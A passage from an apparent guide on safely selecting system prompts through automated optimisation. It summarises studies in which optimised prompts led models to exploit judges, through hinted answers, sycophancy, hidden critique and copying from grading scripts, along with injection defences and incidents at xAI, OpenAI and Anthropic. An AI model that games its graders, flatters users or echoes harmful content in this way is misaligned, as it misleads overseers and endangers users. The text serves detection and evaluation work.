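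In Word Chain, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. A judge graded the whole response, so honest criticism could lower the score. To get the true score, the researchers removed the commentary, had the judge grade the chain again, and averaged that grade with a mark for genuine self-criticism.

| Environment | What the top prompt told the model to do | Score | True score |
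|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, black-square hint | Choose any answer marked with a square | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agree with trusting users, correct sceptical ones | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Word Chain | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Anyone who read these three prompts with the task in mind would see what was wrong. To measure this across all the prompts, the researchers had GPT-5 decide, for each response that used the exploit, whether its prompt stated the exploit. Two people checked a sample of the study's automated judgements, including these, and agreed with them 88% of the time. Most prompts that caused frequent exploitation stated the exploit. Models that had learned the same exploits through training, without a special prompt, mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning.

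These results are probably better than a developer should expect, because three of the four versions of GEPA included an explicit request for the writing model to find exploits. In Hinted MMLU, the request made almost no difference. In each of the other two environments, only one of the nine runs without it produced prompts that caused exploitation more than 60% of the time. In Word Chain, that run's prompts stated the exploit for 32% of the responses that used it, compared with 93% for equally exploitative prompts from runs with the request and 1% for the trained models' reasoning. The 32% is a weak estimate because it comes from a single run. The pharmacy would not ask for exploits, so it would probably see fewer, but any it did see might be harder to spot.

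When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which exploit to look for and had it remove the offending lines from the prompts, exploitation fell and the true score rose in all three environments. In Word Chain, the exploitation rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the true score rose from 0.39 to 0.49. Given just a general definition of cheating, the editor only lowered the Word Chain rate to 43%. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to someone who doesn't know that the user has asked for a critique. The pharmacist who reads a winning prompt therefore also needs to see the customers' questions and the validator's instructions.

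Some edited prompts still caused exploitation. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied answers from the script more often. Another told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions. Also, if the model already uses an exploit without being told, the prompt doesn't have to mention it.

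Long prompts make such lines harder to find. The researchers had a model repeatedly cut pieces from the winning prompts and measure the effect. One prompt shrank from 742 characters to 208 while its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and most of what remained was the exploit. The pharmacy could shorten its winning prompt in the same way and look closely at any sentence whose removal raises the flag rate. If "I have checked this against the product label" accounts for most of the improvement, little of it comes from better dosing advice.

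The study tested simple exploits and used only one model to follow the prompts. The researchers also constructed the true scores themselves, so a higher true score in Targeted Sycophancy does not show that the advice would be good for a real user.

### Scoring the answers with a different judge

A prompt that exploits one judge should lose some of its advantage when another judge scores the same answers. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used ProTeGi, the method based on written criticism, to write prompts for four models. A lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the feedback and scores in one set of runs, and a stricter judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave them in the other. They then scored the final prompts with both judges on 2,541 new questions.

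The table shows each prompt's gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model answering | Tuned to lenient judge: lenient score | Tuned to lenient judge: strict score | Tuned to strict judge: strict score | Tuned to strict judge: lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
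| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt tuned to one judge also improved the other judge's scores, so none of the gains came entirely from exploiting a single judge. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge transferred better. For three of the four models, they scored higher with the strict judge than prompts tuned to that judge. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow prohibitions and references to particular cases, while the lenient judge's led to general advice on structuring a legal answer.

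They recommend tuning with lenient judges, but this would be risky for the pharmacy. The study measured the quality of exam answers, and a judge that is lenient about doses would miss more violations. The difference between the judges could also be partly luck, since they ran only one search, with one random seed, for each combination of model and judge.

Agreement between two judges also doesn't prove that the answers improved. Elganayni and colleagues read ten of the answers with the largest gains and found more detailed, plausible legal analysis. But all ten were also longer, and two judges can share a preference for length. The researchers also tuned a prompt to a panel of judges, using the lowest score any of them gave. That prompt gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one, so tuning to the panel did worse than tuning to either judge alone.

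The pharmacy can easily check the suspicious winning variant by having a second judge, from a different company, score its answers. If one judge flags 2% of the answers and the other flags 10%, somebody should read the answers on which they disagree. If both flag 2%, the variant may be safer, or the same sentence may be causing both judges to pass answers they should flag. To test for the second possibility, the pharmacy can delete that sentence from the answers and score them again, much as the Word Chain researchers did with the commentary.

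### Blind human review

People who grade answers without knowing which are supposed to be better can catch an exploit that works on several judges. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. One copy of the model revised a college application essay, and another graded it and gave feedback, for five rounds. Both used the same rubric as the human graders.

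With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only part of the rubric where human scores also kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end. The same judge gave scores close to the human ones when its context left out the earlier drafts and feedback. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge had different numbers of earlier drafts in their contexts. As a precaution, repair loops could therefore have the validator check each new answer without showing it the previous attempts.

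Pan and colleagues' human review is a good model for comparing prompts. They shuffled the essays from every round and assigned three graders to each. No grader saw more than one version of the same essay, so nobody could reward a draft for being the latest.

The pharmacy should include answers that the validator passed, because a prompt that successfully exploits the validator gets unsafe answers passed. About 4.9% of the suspicious variant's passed answers are unsafe, compared with 0.55% of the current prompt's. If a pharmacist grades 100 passed answers from each, they would find about five unsafe answers from the variant and probably none or one from the current prompt. The chance of finding none from the variant is below 1%. Grading these 200 answers takes a little over three hours, much less than measuring the validator's error rates precisely. The pharmacy should remove the sentence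 about checking the label first, since the pharmacist could use it to identify which variant produced the answer.

A review of 100 passed answers reliably detects an exploit only if it is common. If 1% of a variant's passed answers were unsafe, a sample of 100 would contain no unsafe answers 37% of the time.

### Which check catches which failure

No single check covers all these failures, so the pharmacy needs several.

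| Failure | Check that fits it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states an exploit or drops a correct rule | A pharmacist reads the added and deleted text | Instructions that look harmless |
| The prompt suits one judge's preferences | A different judge scores the same answers | Preferences that both judges share |
| The answers sound safer but are not | A pharmacist grades them blind | Rare or small differences |
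| The software misreads a verdict | Fixed format checks | A wrong verdict in the right format |
| The system has seen the expected answers | A case that no honest system can pass | An exploit that leaves that case alone |

Reading the deleted text can catch failures like the lost tax rules. If a revision removes the instruction to check the time since the last dose, the pharmacist should look up the case that prompted the change, because its label may be wrong.

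Format checks are ordinary code, so persuasive writing doesn't affect them. In Wahi's system, they reject a revision that adds more than one example, makes more than two changes to the instructions, tells the agent to open files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. A language model then reviews the remaining revisions but cannot overturn a rejection. The pharmacy also needs a check on the judge's verdicts. If a verdict is unreadable, the software should record an error and ask the judge again. The pharmacy should then compare the number of errors across variants. This also protects good prompts. One of Wahi's revisions produced correct findings as a list instead of a single record, which crashed the scoring program and could give a sound revision a 0% pass rate.

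Wahi discovered the last check by accident. The reference answer for one contract case wrongly treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No honest review would reach that conclusion, so agents that passed the case must have seen the answer. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. The pharmacy could add a question whose stored answer is to wait 11 hours and 17 minutes. If the assistant passed, either it had access to the stored answers or the judge was no longer comparing answers with them, and either would be a reason to stop and investigate.

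These cases should stay out of the validation score, because a correct assistant fails them. They should also stay out of the failures used to write new prompts, or the new prompts may push the assistant toward the absurd answer. A pass does not prove cheating, since a software bug could also cause one, and a failure is even weaker evidence of honesty. For instance, the sentence about checking the label might mislead the judge on ordinary questions but not on this one.

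The pharmacy should also restrict who can change the scores and comments that reach the prompt writer. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that prompt optimisers were substantially more vulnerable to tampering with feedback than to tampering with queries alone.

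## Whether the selected prompts are safer on new cases and in use

A prompt that passes all these checks has still been tested only on the developer's own cases, usually with one model. Customers will ask other questions, and the company may later switch models. Khan and colleagues at Intel provide an unusually full record of what can happen after a prompt is selected. They ran a selection loop, tested the winning prompts on new cases, found mistakes in their own judging and started again, going through four iterations by November 2026.

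### How the Enmo loop chose its prompts

Their system, Enmo Safety, is a harness, meaning the instructions and software around a model. It first checks each request against keyword rules. If a misinformation rule fires, for example, the harness adds guidance on misinformation to the system prompt. It also uses spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources, such as a document to summarise, as data that the model must not obey. If the request looked risky and the reply contains step-by-step instructions, the harness replaces the reply with a short refusal.

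In each round of the first iteration, GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, read recent failures by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and proposed one change. The software then ran the old and new versions on the same 120 selection cases (90 attacks and 30 harmless requests) from six public benchmarks. A change was kept only if it met the acceptance rule described earlier, which allowed no rise in the unsafe rate and at most a slight rise in refusals.

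Text checks rejected five of the 11 distinct proposals, and scoring rejected four. The other two were clauses meant to reduce over-refusal on tasks that use tools. One told the model not to refuse on general legal grounds when a request fell outside a list of serious harms. It cut refusals of the 30 harmless requests from ten to eight, while unsafe answers stayed at one in 90. The other told the model to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox, a closed test environment. It removed the one remaining unsafe answer and left refusals at eight.

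These differences are tiny. In McNemar's test, two fixes and no breaks give $p = 0.5$, and one fix gives $p = 1$. In the first decision, a platform error lost one of the new version's test cases, leaving it with one unsafe answer in 89 attacks, compared with one in 90 for the old version. The software rejected the clause because the rate had risen. Khan and colleagues changed the software to compare only cases that both versions had answered, and the clause then passed.

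The sandbox clause began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", which doesn't belong in a real product. The model that wrote the clause had only benchmark failures as input, and the loop kept the clause because it helped on benchmark cases. This is mild reward hacking, which a person reading the clause would have noticed.

### Winners that raised harm on a second model

The first held-out test had 150 cases, of which 113 were attacks. Haiku's overall unsafe rate was 1.8% both without the harness and with the selected version. Successful prompt injections fell from 8.0% to zero. But Haiku complied with 2.7% of direct harmful requests with the selected version, whereas it had refused all of them without the harness. All of these replies were political misinformation or professional advice requested as fiction. The selection process had included no fictional requests and had produced no misinformation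 failures. Khan and colleagues think Haiku treated the new clause as permitting anything not on the list of serious harms, which omitted misinformation.

The rise mentioned at the start, from 8.0% unsafe answers to 13.3%, occurred with GPT-5.3-Codex. Successful injections fell from six to four out of 25, but harmful replies to direct requests rose from one to eight out of 75. The model had already been answering all the harmless requests, so clauses against over-refusal could not improve its results there. The harness fixed four cases and broke ten ($p = 0.18$).

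For the second iteration, Khan and colleagues added the missing harms to the list, limited permissive clauses to requests that had triggered no keyword rule, and rejected any change that raised the number of harmful replies on either model. Version 8 had won the first iteration. Version 12 won the second and was tested on 150 new cases, with two runs for most conditions.

| | No harness | Spotlighting only | Version 8 | Version 12 |
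|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, unsafe answers to attacks | 3.1% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, unsafe answers to attacks | 4.5% | 2.7% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| Haiku 4.5, harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 15.8% | 19.7% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, harmless requests refused | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Spotlighting alone matched or beat both selected versions on every measure. None of the paired differences was statistically significant, but based on these figures, a developer had no reason to use anything more complicated.

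### Two faults in the judge

Khan and colleagues then read the outputs marked as failures and found that the judge had mislabelled some of them. When GPT-5.3-Codex summarised a document and mentioned a question planted in it, the judge counted this as obeying the planted text. Most of the successful injections recorded for this model under version 12 and under spotlighting were summaries of this kind.

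The refusal figures were also unreliable. They came from a detector that checked only the opening of each reply. In the second iteration, the detector agreed with the LLM judge on 30.6% of the replies both had labelled, with a kappa of 0.05. The loop had used the detector's refusal counts to select versions 8 and 12.

The corrected judge treats a summary of a planted instruction as safe, and an LLM now labels every reply to a harmless request, so scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Even if every injection that the old judge reported for GPT-5.3-Codex was a mistake, the remaining unsafe answers still rose from 3 to 11 out of 88 in the first iteration, a steeper increase than the published one.

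### The 290 unused cases

With the new judge in place, Khan and colleagues wrote four redesigned versions by hand, but the same selection rule rejected all four. Two of these gave the model only a two-sentence prompt when no keyword rule had fired, because spotlighting alone had done so well. With one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe answers on the selection cases rose from two to eight. The longer safety prompt had been preventing the new failures, which were harmful tool tasks that the keyword rules had not flagged, such as posting a made-up exposé of a company.

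They then drew 290 cases not used in any earlier step, 215 of them attacks, and ran each model once per condition. They also included the rejected redesign that had come closest to passing.

| | No harness | Spotlighting only | Version 12 | Rejected redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, unsafe answers to attacks | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, unsafe answers to attacks | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
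| Haiku 4.5, harmless requests refused | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, harmless requests refused | 13.3% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Version 12 was no longer worse than having no harness. On Haiku, it did exactly as well as spotlighting. On GPT-5.3-Codex, it fixed ten cases and broke three ($p = 0.09$), counting both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Nearly all of this gain was in utility, since needless refusals fell from ten to four out of 75, while unsafe answers fell only from five to four out of 215.

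The rejected redesign equalled or beat version 12 on all four measures. The selection rule had ruled it out because Haiku gave three unsafe answers on the selection cases instead of two. Forbidding any rise in unsafe answers will often lead to wrong rejections on small sets. If two equally safe versions each average 2.5 unsafe answers and their counts vary independently, the new one will look worse about 41% of the time on one model, and about 65% of the time on at least one of two models.

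Deploying the redesign based on these results would mean using the held-out cases to select a prompt. Its record of zero failures in 215 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex also comes from a single run and is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%. Khan and colleagues decided not to use the redesign until someone can test it on another new set of cases.

### Six models

The fourth iteration tested version 12 on six models with 300 new cases, 225 of them attacks. Each model ran once per condition. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the replies, with no human grading. The table shows the share of attacks that got an unsafe answer and the p-values Khan and colleagues report for version 12 against no harness.

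| Model | No harness | Spotlighting only | Version 12 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% | 0.648 |

Khan and colleagues report significant reductions on the two models that were least safe to begin with, and none on the other four. The p-values cannot be for unsafe answers alone, because Gemma's drop from 23 to eight would give at most 0.011, and Qwen's drop from 11 to eight could not give 1.000. They probably include refusals of harmless requests, as the comparison on the 290 cases did. The two significant results come from 18 tests with no correction for multiple testing. Multiplying their p-values by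 18 would raise both above 0.6, and 18 independent tests of a harness that had no effect would produce at least two significant results up to 23% of the time.

The additional safety text in version 12 seems to help models that often comply with harmful requests, but to add nothing measurable to those that already refuse most of them. On the two weakest models, unsafe answers fell from 52 out of 450 with no harness to 48 with spotlighting and 24 with version 12. On the other four, they fell from 41 out of 900 to 28 with spotlighting and 31 with version 12. It therefore makes sense to measure how often a model gives unsafe answers without a harness first. Spotlighting is worth using in any case, since none of the six models obeyed an injection with it.

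The keyword rules contributed little. They flagged 38.7% of the attacks, but the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones. When no rule fired, version 12 told the model that the system had found no sign of harm and instructed the model to complete the task. Khan and colleagues tested this clause with attacks disguised to evade the rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool tasks with the clause and none without the harness. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the figures were 28% and 12%. The invented pharmacy would make the same mistake if its software told the assistant that every unflagged question had passed a safety check, because the assistant would be least careful with the dangerous questions the check had missed.

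A reworded clause that no longer implied the request was safe cut these rates to zero and 8%. But removing or rewording the clause also raised refusals of harmless tool tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points on the four models tested. Each rate comes from only 25 tasks, so a single task changes it by four points. Khan and colleagues adopted the new wording without applying their own selection rule to it, so its effect on other models remains largely untested.

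### Separating better prompts from a better-trained model

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *SafeEvolve*, but their main results combine prompt changes with further training of the model. They also tested the prompt changes with the model frozen, which matters because a developer who rents a model can only change the prompt.

Their loop resembles Enmo's. A language model studies failed tasks and changes one component at a time, and the software keeps the change if the average reward rises by a set margin without a loss of safety, ordinary performance or reliable tool use. In one set of runs, the loop rewrote a fixed safety prompt. In another, it built a library of "skills", short written procedures from which the software picks a few for each task. The prompt and the skills are text that the model reads, so changing them doesn't change its weights.

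The table shows results for two small open models. Attack success is the share of injections that worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The harm score measures compliance with harmful requests on AgentHarm, and utility is the score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks.

| | Original | Rewritten prompt | Skills | Skills and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, attack success | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
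| Qwen3.5-4B, harm score | 56.5 | 43.5 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, utility | 83.1 | 83.9 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, attack success | 13.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, harm score | 35.0 | 25.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, utility | 43.6 | 45.9 | 50.5 | 63.4 |

Text alone produced most of the safety gain. For Qwen3.5-4B, the skills account for about 90% of the fall in the harm score. Training produced the rest but lowered utility by another six points. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training made the model more useful but no safer. The rewritten prompt also helped both models, but less than the skills. This fits the earlier point about storing narrow cases outside the system prompt and retrieving them when relevant.

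On AgentDyn, another injection benchmark, the rewritten prompt raised Qwen3.5-4B's success on ordinary tasks from 15.0% to 20.0% but lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 20.0% to 11.7%.

Mao and colleagues also gave the prompt and skills written for Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged, to other models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little, possibly because it could not follow the guidance. Another 4-billion-parameter model became safer and also did better on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model became safer but sometimes completed fewer ordinary tasks while under attack. Transfer worked better here than in Enmo's first iteration, possibly because these models had many more unsafe answers to prevent than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

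### The same safety prompt on three models

A developer can also write a safety prompt by hand instead of searching for one. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests that a model has to piece together from scattered parts of its input. Models that reliably refuse an openly harmful request often comply with these. The researchers added a system prompt to ask the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful.

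| Model | Safe answers, before | Safe answers, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The prompt made all three models much safer on these attacks. It also made GPT-5.2 refuse nearly six times as many harmless requests, while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the prompt's wording. The safety figures somewhat overstate how safe the models were, because Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if an LLM judge gave it the worst of five scores. Partly harmful answers therefore counted as safe.

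Whether preventing harmful answers justifies the extra refusals depends on how common the attacks are. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 requests to GPT-5.2 are attacks of this kind. The prompt would prevent about two harmful answers. It would also cause about 1,100 extra refusals if all the harmless requests were as sensitive as the ones in the test, or about 55 if one in twenty were. A developer might accept either figure if the two harmful answers could lead to deaths. A benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests doesn't show how many extra refusals to expect in use for each harmful answer prevented.

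### What developers found after release

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing before the release had shown no regressions. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the added line, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

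This case concerned coding quality, not safety, but the same thing could happen with a safety prompt. The original tests did not cover what the new line damaged. Two unrelated changes in March had also made the product worse for different users at different times, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation.

xAI's chatbot Grok is a clearer safety case. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. On the night of July 7, a software update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Staff noticed the replies the next morning and ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. They blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people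 who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo hate speech already present in a thread.

The last two instructions would pass most reviews, since they could appear in any friendly chatbot's prompt. A test on ordinary posts would probably have missed the problem too, because the problem depended on what other users had written. The explanation may also be incomplete. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to another instruction, added the weekend before, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction as well.

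A week later xAI changed the prompt again. Willison (2025) describes how Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for them, and later extended it with the words "even when asked". In its statements, xAI identified the prompt lines involved and its fixes but gave no rates of harmful replies before and after. The statements therefore show how a developer traced a failure, but not how much safer the new prompt was.

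Two months before the July incident, someone at xAI had changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said in a statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to add checks on employees' edits, publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The July instructions instead arrived through a code update, which a review of prompt edits can miss, so a developer should also inspect the complete text that the software sends to the model.

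Trials with real users can also mislead. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved new training rather than prompt selection, but the release process was similar. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, reinforce their negative emotions and encourage impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. A customer who wants another dose may likewise give a thumbs-up to an assistant that approves it.

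OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the damage quickly, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old model.

### Steps before and during a release

After its April problem, Anthropic committed to running broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continuing its line-by-line experiments, and rolling out risky changes gradually. These commitments and the other cases suggest a release procedure for the invented pharmacy.

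1. **Test the prompt on every model that will use it.** The pharmacy should compare the new prompt with the current one on unused cases, and include any backup model. If a clause helps only one model, the software should add it only for that model.
2. **Remove one line at a time.** If the prompt has 12 lines, the pharmacy runs 12 shortened versions on the same questions and looks at both unsafe answers and needless referrals. If two lines each cause the same fault, removing either one changes nothing, so the pharmacy should also test removing related lines together.
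3. **Have a pharmacist review the result.** The pharmacist reads the complete text that reaches the model and tries some difficult conversations, including long ones. As OpenAI's experience suggests, the pharmacist should be able to stop the release even if every score looks good.
4. **Start with a small share of customers.** The pharmacy leaves the new prompt running for a set period before extending it, and makes no other changes at the same time. If it has changed the prompt, the model and the validator together, it won't know which one to undo.
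5. **Keep the old prompt ready.** The pharmacy stores the old prompt together with its model version and software settings, practises switching back, and decides in advance what will trigger the switch.

A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad prompt can hurt, and it quickly reveals severe problems. If the new prompt made 20% of answers unsafe, a pharmacist would have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one among the first 14. Rare harms are another matter. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs

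$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.001(0.999)+0.002(0.998)]}{(0.002-0.001)^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

conversations in each group. This is the earlier sample-size formula with $\rho = 0$, because the two groups of customers ask different questions. The 80 flags in the pharmacy's monthly log correspond to about 865 answers. Even if it split its customers evenly and each conversation had one answer, collecting 47,000 conversations would take about four and a half years.

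The figure also depends on somebody grading every conversation correctly. If the pharmacy compared only the validator's flag rates, the difference would shrink to 0.085 percentage points and false flags would obscure it. The pharmacy would then need more than a million conversations per group.

Larger changes are detectable in a reasonable time. Detecting a rise in the assistant's unsafe rate from 5% to 10%, measured before the validator removes anything, takes about 430 graded answers per group, or roughly one month of the pharmacy's traffic.

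Pairing would help with the rarer harms. Before the release, the pharmacy could run the new prompt on questions that customers send to the current one, without showing anyone the new answers. If the two prompts' failures had a correlation of 0.5, about 12,400 questions would be enough to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. This works best for single questions, because in a longer conversation the customer's next message depends on the answer they saw.

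Even that is too many for a small service, so it cannot wait for a significant rise in harm before switching back. The pharmacy could instead have a pharmacist examine every serious error or complaint during the rollout and run the same question several times under both prompts. If the model repeatedly approves a dangerous dose under the new prompt but refuses it under the old one, the pharmacy should switch back that day and add the question to the cases used to write the next variant.
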